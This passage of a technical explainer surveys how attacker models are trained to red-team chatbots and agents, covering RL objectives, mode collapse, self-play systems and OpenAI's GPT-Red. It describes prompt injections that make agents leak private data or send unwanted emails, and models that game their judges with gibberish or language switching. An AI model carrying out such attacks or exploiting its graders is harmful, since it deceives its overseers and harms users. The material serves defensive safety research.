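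They first asked the attacker for a list of questions to ask someone, without any training. Of half a million questions, 3.7% drew an offensive reply, which gave 18,444 failures. They then fine-tuned the attacker on questions that had worked, and finally trained it by reinforcement learning while the chatbot stayed fixed. In simplified notation, the attacker $\pi$ learned to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\big[-\log\big(1-r(x,y)\big)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

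Here $x$ is a question, $y$ is the chatbot's reply, and $r(x,y)$ is the judge's estimate of the probability that the reply is offensive. The reward rises steeply as the judge becomes more certain, from about 0.7 when $r$ is 50% to 4.6 when $r$ is 99%. The second part penalizes the attacker for drifting away from natural text. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the attacker's choice of words has moved from that of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the attacker before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, the attacker could end up writing gibberish or asking the same question repeatedly.

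With the weakest penalty that Perez and colleagues report, over 40% of the attacker's questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The attacker had found one kind of question that worked and kept asking it. This narrowing to a few successful attacks is called mode collapse.

The formula itself explains part of the problem. If $\bar R(x)$ is the average reward for question $x$, the best possible attacker asks it with probability

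$$\pi^*(x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{\bar R(x)/\beta}.$$

Suppose that two questions are equally common at the start, and that the judge rates the replies to them 95% and 86% likely to be offensive. A developer would want to fix both problems. The two questions earn rewards of about 3.0 and 2.0. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the best attacker asks the first question about 8 times as often as the second. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it asks the first about 30,000 times as often, so it almost never asks the second.

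Real training makes this worse, because the attacker can learn only from attacks it has tried. After an early success, it tries similar attacks more often and has fewer chances to discover different ones. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, point out that the objective does not reward the attacker for trying something new, since the thousandth copy of an attack receives the same reward as the first.

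A stronger penalty makes the attacker's questions more varied but keeps it close to a model that was not very good at attacking. With the strongest penalty they tested, Perez and colleagues got questions about as varied and effective as a set that paid people had written. However, the judge rated 36% of the human questions as offensive in themselves, compared with at most 19% of those from reinforcement learning, which suggests that people and automated attackers find different failures.

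Mode collapse matters most when the aim is to train a defender, which may only learn to be wary of the word "invisible".

### Rewarding variety

Hong and colleagues added a reward for novelty. Their system stores every attack the attacker writes during training and compares each new one with all the earlier ones. One score measures overlap in wording, and another compares sentence embeddings to catch attacks that have the same meaning in different words. An attack that closely resembles earlier ones earns a smaller reward, so the attacker gains less by repeating a trick. The researchers also added an entropy bonus, which rewards less predictable choices.

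The attacker wrote much more varied attacks and was at least as successful as one without the novelty reward. Simpler fixes helped less. Increasing $\beta$ made attacks more varied but less effective, and sampling the attacker's words more randomly gave only part of the gain. The entropy bonus had little effect by itself, because an attacker can be very random within a small set of attacks. To move beyond that set, it needs a record of what it has already tried.

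Hong and colleagues trained an attacker with only 137 million parameters that found 196 prompts that drew replies rated toxic from Llama 2 7B Chat, a model that had scored 0% for toxicity in its developer's tests. The published examples are mostly strange refusals of innocent questions. In one, a user asks about being a doctor and the model replies that a language model cannot be one. The judge's score for that reply is a 94% chance of being toxic. The attacker seems to have found some of the judge's mistakes as well as some real oddities in the target. Rewarding novelty does not protect against this, because a judge can make many different mistakes.

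In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) separated choosing an attack's goal from learning how to achieve it. A language model first writes thousands of specific goals, such as getting a chatbot to explain a particular crime. It also writes a test for each goal, such as whether the response explains that crime. The goals are easy to vary because they don't have to work as attacks. The attacker then receives one goal at a time and learns to achieve it.

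The attacker used the same trick even when it was given different goals. Beutel and colleagues therefore had it make several attempts at each goal while seeing its earlier ones, and rewarded each new attempt for differing from the most similar earlier one. To make it vary its tactics and not just its subject, in one version they removed the part of each attack's embedding that described the goal and compared only what was left. They multiplied the separate rewards together. With a sum, the attacker could have offset low variety with a higher success rate, but with a product, a very low score on any one part makes the total low.

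This method was tested on jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo and compared with methods like those of Perez and Hong. Diversity here is the average difference between the embeddings of attacks, so a higher number means more variety.

| Attacker | Success rate per attack | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted with an example, no training | 1% | 0.24 |
| Trained for success only | 96% | 0.02 |
| Trained with novelty rewards | 69% | 0.08 |
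| Trained with separate goals | 89% | 0.11 |
| Trained with separate goals and rewards for differing from past attempts | 86% | 0.15 |

The full method kept most of the success and recovered more than half of the variety. But results varied a lot between runs, especially with novelty rewards, where the success rate had a spread of 42 points over three runs. The attacker also tended to drift from its assigned goals. Half of its reward for success came from a general detector of unsafe text, which was easier to trigger than the test for each specific goal. By that specific test, the full method succeeded only 3% of the time.

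Separate goals had a clearer advantage for prompt injection. A general detector of harmful text doesn't work for these attacks, because a planted instruction can ask for something that would be acceptable if the user had wanted it. Using a test for each goal, Beutel and colleagues trained an attacker that succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 2% for an untrained one. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) diversifies attacks in another way, by starting from a detailed list of risks and working down to individual test cases.

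By 2026, researchers were using attackers trained this way to test defences against prompt injection. *Learning to Inject* (2026) describes an attacker rewarded both for getting an agent to carry out the planted instruction and for letting it finish the user's job. A developer running a test can check whether the user's job was finished, which an outside attacker often couldn't do. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes training a separate small attacker on each version of a model, with and without defences. This is a harder test than replaying old attacks, because a defence may have learned to recognise only those. *PISmith* (2026) describes another attacker for testing defences and suggests that this attacker could also help train them.

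### Taking turns

Once an attacker has found a target's weaknesses, the developer can retrain the target on them, then train the attacker again on the improved model. Meta's MART does this in rounds. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, started with two copies of a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model and about 1,700 handwritten attack prompts. In each round:

- The attacker writes new prompts similar to ones that worked before.
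- The defender answers them, and two judges score each answer for safety and for helpfulness.
- The attacker trains on the prompts that drew unsafe answers.
- The defender trains on its own answers that scored well for both safety and helpfulness.

The helpfulness judge is meant to keep the defender from learning blunt refusals. It worked fairly well, as helpfulness scores fell by only 3% to 4% between the first and fourth rounds.

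On a fixed set of test prompts, the share of unsafe answers fell from 31.4% before training to 15.4%, 10.1%, 5.9% and 4.8% over the four rounds. The attacker's new attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time in the first round, 31.9% in the second, 20.3% in the third and 10.2% in the fourth. The attacker therefore did slightly better in the second round even though results on the fixed test clearly improved.

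The same safety judge had chosen the training data and measured the results, so the defender could have learned to score well with the judge without becoming safer. Ge and colleagues checked this by asking people to label the answers. By these labels, the defender had improved, but less than the judge's scores indicated. Unsafe answers fell by about half, from 17.2% to 8.0%, rather than by 85%.

Ge and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the attacker no longer found enough successful prompts to train on. The defender may have become robust, but the attacker learned only by imitating its own earlier successes, so it may instead have been unable to find new attacks. The researchers suggested adding human red-teamers or other kinds of attack at that point. Ready-made GCG attacks drew the most harmful answers in the first round but quickly stopped working because the defender learned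 to recognise their odd appearance.

*SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2024) used a similar loop with Llama 3 8B, but trained both models on pairs of good and bad outputs, so each learned from failures as well as successes. The defender's pairs were a safe and an unsafe answer to the same attack, and training raised the probability of the safe answer relative to the unsafe one. The attacker was trained in the same way on pairs of successful and failed attacks. Over three rounds, the share of unsafe answers on a fixed test set fell from 62.2% to 21.4%, 11.0% and then 7.0%. The defender didn't become more likely to refuse harmless requests.

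Diao and colleagues also tested every version of the attacker against every version of the defender. The table shows the success rate per response, where round 0 means the models before the loop began.

| | Defender 0 | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 0 | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| Attacker 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| Attacker 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
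| Attacker 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

Defenders get better at resisting a given attacker along each row, and attackers get better at breaking a given defender down each column. The final defender gives only 7.0% unsafe answers on the fixed test and resists the original attacker 97% of the time, but the newest attacker succeeds against it 74% of the time.

This gap comes from the lag between rounds. Defender 3 trained on attacker 2's attacks, which succeed against it only 24.9% of the time. Meanwhile, attacker 3 learned from what had worked on defender 2, and defender 3 never trained on the resulting attacks. Another round would train the defender on those attacks but would also produce attacker 4, so the defender is one round behind whenever the developer stops.

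The lag also wastes effort within a round. The system collects all the attacks for a round before it updates the defender, so the defender keeps training on some attacks that stopped working after the first few training steps. The attacker also spends the round learning to beat a defender that is about to change.

Splitting the same work into more rounds shortens the lag. Diao and colleagues took the data from all three rounds and trained the original model on it in one go. That model gave unsafe answers to 26.8% of the test prompts, compared with 7.0% for the model trained in rounds. This fits Redwood Research's advice to retrain after each small batch of attacks. *MTSA* (2025) extends training in rounds to conversations of several turns, in which an attacker can approach its goal gradually.

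### Use in commercial products

Google DeepMind used automated attacks to train Gemini 2.5 against prompt injection. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) focus mainly on an attacker who plants text in an email or calendar entry to make the model send a user's private information to a stranger. They could build a highly successful attack on an undefended earlier version, Gemini 2.0 Flash, for less than $10.

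To make the training data, Gemini's developers first generated a wide range of conversations in which the model used tools and had access to invented private data. They then ran several automated attacks on these conversations and used the best attacks as seeds for many thousands more. Finally, they added a warning to the model's instructions, had it respond to each attack, and kept only the responses in which it ignored the planted text and did what the user had asked. They fine-tuned the model on these examples and also used reinforcement learning. The training data included attacks through email, but they left out the calendar tool to test whether the defence would carry over to it.

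They then ran fresh attacks on the new model using three methods. Beam Search builds strings of seemingly random tokens, while TAP and Actor Critic write ordinary language. The rates below are for each method's best attack, as a share of test conversations.

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
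| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

On average, the success rate fell from 89% to 42%. The training almost eliminated attacks made of random tokens, including those through the calendar, but did much less against attacks in ordinary language. TAP's success rate through the calendar hardly changed. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater ability may have made it more vulnerable here, because a model that is better at following instructions can also be better at following planted ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training.

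Before running the fresh attacks, the researchers tried 1,799 old ones they had developed against Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on the new model. They write that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had stopped there. In SEAS, old attacks also made the defender look more robust than it was.

The training caused no noticeable loss of general ability. It also worked better when combined with a simple defence, a warning after the untrusted text against revealing private information. With the warning, TAP succeeded in the calendar test 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. Most of the protection in that test therefore came from the warning, which has a drawback, since users sometimes want the model to share private information.

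OpenAI trained a model to attack the agent in Atlas, a web browser that can click, type and send emails for its user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that an attack on such an agent may succeed or fail only after many steps, which gives the attacker very little to learn from. OpenAI therefore lets the attacker test drafts while it is still reasoning. A simulator runs the agent on each draft and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions, and the attacker can revise and retest several times before choosing a final version. This gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage over outsiders, who can't see the agent's full reasoning.

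The attacker learned to lead the agent through harmful tasks that took tens or even hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI says the attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in external reports.

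When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent against it, giving priority to attacks that currently succeed. It also uses the records of successful attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the model. By December 2025 it had given all Atlas users a version of the agent trained this way. OpenAI published no attack success rates from before and after the training, so outsiders cannot tell how much safer the agent became. The company considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In 2026 it trained an attacker, GPT-Red, at the same time as the models GPT-Red attacks.

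## How are an attacker and a defender trained together?

In SEAS, the final defender remained vulnerable to the newest attacker because the two models learned in separate rounds. Joint training updates both in one run, so they adapt to each other at every step or every few steps. Setting the rewards is hard because each side can score well in ways that don't make the defender safer. Self-RedTeam shows most of these problems in a simple setting, with one model playing both roles.

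### One round of Self-RedTeam

A round starts from a seed, which is a short, plain request. Liu and colleagues took 26,000 seeds from WildJailbreak, a public collection. Half are harmful, and the other half are harmless but similar in form. The round then has five steps:

1. The model receives a seed and the attacker's instructions. It reasons privately about how to disguise a harmful seed, or how to make a harmless one look dangerous, and writes a new version of the request.
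2. The same model receives the new request with the defender's instructions. It can't see the seed or the attacker's reasoning. It reasons privately and writes an answer.
3. A judge reads the request and the answer, without the reasoning behind either. It gives three yes-or-no labels: whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.
4. The system turns the labels into a reward for each role.
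5. The system updates the model on both the attacks and the answers, and the updated model writes the next batch.

Half of the seeds skip the first step and go to the defender unchanged, so the model also trains on plain requests. The judge is WildGuard, a separate model with 7 billion parameters that doesn't change during training.

Let $q$, $h$ and $f$ be the three labels, each 1 for yes and 0 for no: $q$ for a harmful request, $h$ for a harmful answer and $f$ for a refusal. The defender's reward for the outcome is

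$$R_D = r_{\text{harm}}\,(1-2h) \;+\; r_{\text{refusal}}\,(1-2\,|q-f|),$$

and the attacker's is $R_A=-R_D$. The first part gives the defender $r_{\text{harm}}$ for a harmless answer and takes away the same amount for a harmful one. The second part gives it $r_{\text{refusal}}$ for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and takes away that amount for doing the opposite. If both amounts are 1, the possible outcomes are:

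| Request | Answer | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmful help | −2 | +2 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | 0 | 0 |

The third row includes safe alternatives, such as telling someone where to get help when they ask how to make a poison. The defender earns less for such an answer than for a flat "no", unless the judge counts it as a refusal.

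### Why the game needs extra rules

With only harmful seeds, the defender could win every round by refusing everything. Harmless seeds penalize that strategy. They also let the attacker gain by making an innocent request look so suspicious that the defender refuses it.

The attacker still does better with harmful requests, since its reward in the table is at most 0 for a harmless request but can be 2 for a harmful one. The judge labels the rewritten request, not the seed, so the attacker could raise its reward by turning harmless seeds into harmful requests. The defender would then see few harmless rewrites and could again score well by refusing everything. Liu and colleagues therefore add a faithfulness reward. The attacker gains a fixed amount if the judge's label for the rewritten request matches the seed's, and loses that amount if it doesn't. This check is coarse because an attacker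 could change the subject completely and still pass.

The opposed rewards create another difficulty when one model plays both roles. Reinforcement learning makes an output more likely if it did better than average and less likely if it did worse. The size of the push depends on the output's advantage, which here is its reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. Liu and colleagues normalise the advantages separately for each role $P$:

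$$\hat A_P=\frac{A_P-\text{mean}(A_P)}{\text{std}(A_P)}.$$

Liu and colleagues found that comparing attacks only with other attacks, and defenses only with other defenses, was critical for training one model on opposite rewards. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the defender wins 90% of rounds. If the system pooled the two roles, the average would be 0, so a successful attack would count +1 and a failed one −1. Because failures are nine times as common, the attacker would mostly learn what to avoid. When the system separates the roles, a successful attack counts +3 and a failed one −0.33, so the attacker learns most from the few attacks that worked. The defender likewise learns most from its few mistakes.

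None of these rewards measures answer quality. If the judge labels gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal, the defender earns the full reward for giving it in reply to a harmless request. The penalty for drifting makes this unlikely, but quality can still decline. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, Qwen2.5-14B's score fell from 36.9% to 21.0% after self-play. Liu and colleagues restored it to 38.1% by mixing in supervised training on 30,000 examples. The original model had written the answers in these examples, so they mainly preserve its old way of answering.

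The private reasoning seems to have caused most of that loss. Self-play without it scored 37.7% with no supervised data. Liu and colleagues kept the reasoning partly because it reduced over-refusal in Llama 3.1 8B. Before they added supervised data, the version with reasoning answered 85% of harmless requests that looked like attacks, and the version without it answered 53%.

### Later designs

Researchers have since changed almost every part of this loop. Safety Self-Play (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Be Your Own Red Teamer*) keeps the single model but trains it again on past failures. AdvGame (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*) uses two models and a judge that compares answers instead of scoring them. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) first trains the attacker on worked examples, then trains the two models in turns. *TriPlay-RL*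 (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains the judge as well. Microsoft's AdvGRPO (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to Attack and Defend*) trains its attacker to hold a conversation.

The table counts rewards as opposed if one side's gain is the other's loss, leaving aside bonuses for format and faithfulness.

| System | Models trained | Updates | Opposed rewards? | What the judge gives |
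|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | One, in both roles | Together | Yes | Three labels |
| Safety Self-Play | One, in both roles | Together | Yes | A score from 1 to 5 |
| AdvGame | Two | Together | No | A choice between two outputs |
| MAGIC | Two | In turn | Yes | Labels for harm and refusal |
| TriPlay-RL | Three, including the judge | In turn | No | One of three classes |
| AdvGRPO | Two | In turn | Partly | Several scores from 0 to 1 |

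### One model or two

Liu and colleagues give two reasons for using one model as both attacker and defender. This saves the memory a second model would need, and it lets the model find its own weaknesses instead of adapting to an outside attacker's patterns.

A model trained to refuse harmful requests may also refuse to write attacks. In samples from Self-RedTeam's training, Llama 3.1 8B refused the attacker's task 25% of the time, while the Qwen models refused less than 0.11%. A version of Llama whose safety training had been removed beforehand still refused 7% of the time. Each refusal wastes a round because the defender gets no attack to train on. Paulus and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that a model able to write harmful attacks is unsafe to use as a defender.

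When the attacker and defender are separate models, developers can prepare the attacker on its own first. For their Llama experiments, Paulus and colleagues started the attacker from a version without safety training. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried several such models and found that they were not automatically good attackers. They therefore trained their attacker alone first, with GPT-4.1 as a fixed target, so that the defender would not dominate from the start. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned their attacker on examples covering 20 ways to rewrite a request, with reasoning supplied by Gemini 2.5 Pro. These examples give the attacker more to build on, but Wen and colleagues acknowledge that what it later explores depends heavily on them.

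Methods also differ in when the two models learn. AdvGame updates both at every step. MAGIC and AdvGRPO freeze one model while the other trains for a number of steps, then swap. MART and SEAS also work in rounds, but in MAGIC and AdvGRPO the models keep producing new attacks and answers during training, so the learning model doesn't train on a stock of old ones. Wen and colleagues chose to alternate because the defender sees the attack before it answers. The defender can look for the best answer to each attack while the attacker is frozen, and the attacker can then look for the best attack on the frozen defender. Paulus and colleagues consider alternation inefficient and potentially unstable. No published comparison changes only the timing, so it is hard to say who is right.

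### Opposed or separate rewards

If the attacker's reward is the defender's with the sign reversed, the attacker gains from anything bad for the defender. Paulus and colleagues point out that this makes the attacker's task too easy. Their judge checks for helpful answers to harmless requests and for deflections of harmful ones, meaning replies that give safe information on a related subject. Gibberish is neither, so an attacker with reversed rewards could win by confusing the defender until it wrote nonsense. The defender would then learn to withstand confusion, but confusion is not the danger developers most want to remove.

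AdvGame instead gives the attacker its own goal, which is to make the defender comply when the seed request is harmful and deflect when it is harmless. The attacker succeeds by making the defender mistake one kind of request for the other, and it gains nothing from gibberish.

The argument applies less directly to Self-RedTeam, because its attacker gets a reward of only 0 when the defender answers a harmful request with nonsense, and −2 when the request is harmless. Self-RedTeam has the opposite weakness, because its defender loses no reward by answering harmless requests with nonsense.

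Safety Self-Play has the simplest rewards. Its judge gives each answer a score $s$ from 1, for a refusal or a safe redirection, to 5, for full compliance with the harmful request. The rewards are

$$r_{\text{att}}=\frac{s-1}{4},\qquad r_{\text{def}}=\frac{5-s}{4},$$

so they always add up to 1. A partly harmful answer gives both sides something to improve on, which a yes-or-no label can't do. But Wang and colleagues train on 5,000 harmful goals and no harmless ones, so nothing in the reward discourages blanket refusal. The trained models refused about a quarter of the safe prompts in one test. That was less than with four other defences, but Wang and colleagues give no figure for the models before training.

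AdvGRPO sends harmless requests directly to the defender. Its attacker works only on harmful goals, so it never learns to provoke a needless refusal. The defender trains on ordinary harmless requests, without the deceptive ones that Self-RedTeam's attacker writes.

### Scores or comparisons

Paulus and colleagues argue that language models are bad at applying the same standard to thousands of answers scored one at a time, and better at choosing between two answers. In AdvGame, the attacker writes two versions of each seed and the defender writes two answers to each version. The judge picks the better answer in each pair, then picks the better attack by comparing the defender's answers to the two versions. An attack that keeps the meaning of its seed always beats one that doesn't.

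Both models learn from these choices by direct preference optimisation. For an attack $x$ with a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$, the defender's loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the defender, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the defender before training, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as training makes the winning answer more likely relative to the losing one. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the defender moves from its starting point. The attacker has the same loss, with its two attacks in place of the two answers.

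AdvGame also keeps a moving average of each model's recent versions, and these averaged models write the attacks and answers used in training. The average changes slowly, which keeps each model from adapting too strongly to the other's latest version. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained with the full version of AdvGame, 8.5% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded against it. The rate was 30.8% when the judge scored each answer separately, and 49.5% when the current models wrote the training data instead of the averaged ones.

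Scores are still the more common choice. MAGIC, TriPlay-RL and AdvGRPO all use versions of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several outputs for the same input, scores each, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Paulus and colleagues also tried GRPO and found it unstable, though they don't claim it always is.

AdvGRPO is an attempt to train an attacker and a defender together. The attacker receives one score for how far the defender's response achieves the harmful goal, and another for whether the attack is coherent, sticks to the goal and follows the assigned strategy. Attackers that reason first get a third score for their reasoning. If the scores were added directly, the one that varies most would dominate the total, so the system normalises each score within its group before adding them.

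Suppose an attacker makes eight attempts at one goal. Seven score 0 on achieving the goal and one scores 0.1, while the scores for writing range from 0.2 to 0.9. If the two scores were simply added, the partial success would hardly count, and the attacker would learn to write polished attacks that fail. After normalisation, the partial success is 2.6 standard deviations above the group's average. A score of 0.01 would be just as far above, so the method can also magnify small errors by the judge.

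Bullwinkel and colleagues also had to block some shortcuts. Their attackers often answered the harmful request instead of writing an attack, so text laid out like an answer scores zero for writing quality. A defender could evade the judge by switching languages, so it gets no reward for replying to an English request largely in a non-Latin script. Training was stable enough to produce competitive defenders, although the attacks became less varied as it went on.

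### Single messages or conversations

In most of these systems, the attacker sends one message and the defender answers it. Human red-teamers can spread an attack over many turns, as some did in Anthropic's bounty.

AdvGRPO trains its attacker on multi-turn conversations. The attacker sees each reply before it writes its next message, and the conversation ends early if the judge scores a reply above 0.9 for achieving the goal. An earlier method, SEMA, had the attacker write all its messages in advance, so it couldn't learn to respond to a refusal.

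The system scores every turn separately so that the attacker can learn which message worked. With one score for the whole conversation, a useless message would share the credit for a later success. But with separate scores, a message that only sets up a later one gets almost no credit for achieving the goal. The writing score partly makes up for this, because in conversations it also covers how well the messages build on each other.

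Wen and colleagues describe MAGIC as a multi-turn framework, but in its training algorithm the attacker writes a single rewritten request for each seed. To produce longer attacks, they change the attacker's instructions so that it takes earlier replies into account, but they don't train it on example conversations.

### Replaying failures and retraining the judge

A defender that trains only against the latest attacks may forget how to handle older ones. Safety Self-Play therefore stores two kinds of failure: attacks that the defender handled badly, and goals for which the attacker couldn't find a good attack. It chooses what to replay by ranking each stored item $i$ by

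$$(1-\bar r_i)+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}}.$$

The first term favours items with a low latest reward $\bar r_i$. The second favours items that the system has seldom replayed, where $n_i$ is the number of replays, $N$ is the number of stored items and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. With 1,000 items, the square root is 2.6 for an item never replayed and 0.8 after nine replays, so the system soon returns to neglected failures. The system removes an item once the model's reward for it passes a threshold.

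If the judge is fixed, both players can learn to exploit its mistakes. Tan and colleagues retrain TriPlay-RL's judge on exchanges from the game, which several other models label by majority vote. Retraining lets the judge adapt to new kinds of answer, but it inherits any error that most of the labelling models share.

The judge gives the defender −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a bare refusal, and 1 for an answer that is safe and helpful. Self-RedTeam gives the full reward for refusing a harmful request, but here the defender must also offer something useful to earn it. The attacker earns reward for succeeding against several different models and for keeping the meaning of the original request. It loses some reward if an attack resembles its earlier successes, much as in Hong and colleagues' method.

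### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

These systems use small models, mostly with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and train mainly on harmful chat requests. GPT-Red applies joint training to agents and is much larger. Wallace and colleagues report that it took about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models.

Most of the training scenarios come from tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models, such as searching the web, handling email and writing code. In each one, the defender starts an ordinary task, and the system interrupts it when it is about to read outside content. The attacker, GPT-Red, receives a goal, such as getting the defender to send a secret key to an outside server, and may change a limited part of that content.

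Every scenario has a threat model that defines what the attacker controls and knows. GPT-Red might be able to edit the text of one web page, the body of one email or a few unimportant files, but not the user's own instructions to the agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original content. Like the attacker that OpenAI trained for Atlas, it can test draft attacks on the defender a limited number of times, and it often sees the probabilities the defender gave to each word. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the threat model's rules, and GPT-Red gets no reward for it. Without these checks, it could learn tricks that no real attacker could use.

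GPT-Red then submits a final attack. The system discards the test runs, inserts the attack and lets the defender continue. GPT-Red succeeds if the defender carries out the malicious goal. The defender succeeds only if it ignores the planted instruction and finishes the user's task. Both sides fail if the defender stops work, so the game is not zero-sum. For this to be fair, the attack must leave the user's task possible. For example, if GPT-Red replaces an image that the defender needs, the new image must keep the facts required to answer the user.

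Other kinds of scenarios have different rewards. In direct prompt injections, where the attacker types into the chat, a program can often check whether the defender broke a rule, such as never revealing a number, and the attacker and defender usually have opposed rewards. For jailbreaks, a judge measures how close the response comes to the most harmful answer possible. The system rejects attacks in which the attacker supplies the forbidden material and only asks the defender to translate it, because the attacker would learn nothing new from the answer. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, images and long conversations than on other attacks.

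In early experiments with a single defender, the attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Perez and colleagues saw the same mode collapse with a fixed target, so letting the defender learn does not always prevent it. Wallace and colleagues solved this by using many defenders, especially ones that resist different kinds of attack. An attacker that meets a different defender in each scenario can't rely on one kind of attack, and does better if it first probes for that defender's weaknesses.

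They tested this by training an attacker against nine defenders and then trying the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. Many didn't transfer, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them. The nine defenders were frozen, however, so the test shows the value of variety but not the effect of joint training. TriPlay-RL also uses several defenders, but its attacker gets the highest reward for a single attack that works on all of them. That may be why Tan and colleagues need a separate penalty for repetition.

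For the final run, OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 and used a range of its past models as defenders, up to and including GPT-5.5. It also mixed in ordinary training tasks so that GPT-Red would stay good at following instructions and using tools.

### From GPT-Red to GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6, the model that OpenAI released to users, was not one of the defenders in that run. According to its announcement, OpenAI used GPT-Red to write prompt injections for GPT-5.6's training after GPT-Red's training had finished. Wallace and colleagues ranked some of these attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. This training was part of GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning, which included many other tasks.

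This method is therefore a hybrid of joint training and training against a fixed attacker. The attacker was first trained jointly with defenders, whose main role was to make it stronger. GPT-5.6 then learned from the output of that attacker, which no longer changed. Self-RedTeam instead keeps the jointly trained defender as the final model and uses the attacker only to improve it.

The hybrid lets OpenAI use the same attacker for several models and keep GPT-Red's skills out of the models it releases, which a single shared model would not allow. But the lag between attacker and defender returns, because GPT-Red did not learn new attacks as GPT-5.6 learned to resist its existing ones. OpenAI did let GPT-Red attack the finished GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks after each attempt. That is a harder test than replaying old attacks, but an easier one than using an attacker trained against GPT-5.6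 itself.

OpenAI used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red to train previous models, beginning with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. It plans to keep training stronger attackers and defenders, so GPT-5.6 could become a defender for GPT-Red's successor. Over several releases, this works like MART, but with a far stronger attacker and months between rounds.

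## What does the equilibrium argument guarantee?

Liu and colleagues prove that if the attacker and defender in Self-RedTeam reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every prompt. This is their mathematical argument for training both at once. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player gains by changing its strategy alone. In *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Natasha Jaques, one of the system's senior authors, adds that each repair forces the attacker to look for something new, so the attacker should eventually cover the whole space of attacks. Jaques is more cautious about the conclusion, saying that the game is "at least pointing us in the right direction" towards a provably safe model.

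The proof is short and valid. How far its conclusion applies to a trained model depends on how closely the training matches the game in the proof.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem uses a simpler game than the one in training. The attacker sends a prompt $a$, the defender replies with an answer $d$, and a judge assigns the defender a reward $r(a,d)$ between −1 and 1. The attacker's reward is $-r(a,d)$. An unsafe answer earns the defender −1, a safe answer earns at least 0, and a refusal earns 0 for any prompt.

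Let $V(A,D)$ be the defender's average reward when the attacker uses strategy $A$ and the defender uses strategy $D$, and let $(A^*,D^*)$ be an equilibrium. The proof has three steps:

1. The defender could refuse everything, which earns 0 against any attacker. At equilibrium it can't gain by switching to this strategy, so $V(A^*,D^*)\ge 0$.
2. Suppose $D^*$ gives an unsafe answer to some prompt. The attacker could then send that prompt every time, and the defender's average reward would be −1.
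3. The attacker would gain by switching, because −1 is less than $V(A^*,D^*)$. But at equilibrium it can't gain by switching, so no such prompt exists.

The argument applies even to prompts that the attacker never sends at equilibrium, because the attacker could send them. It holds only if both the attacker and the defender are free to change. If the attacker is fixed, the best defender against it may still be unsafe on prompts that the attacker never sends.

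### A game with two requests

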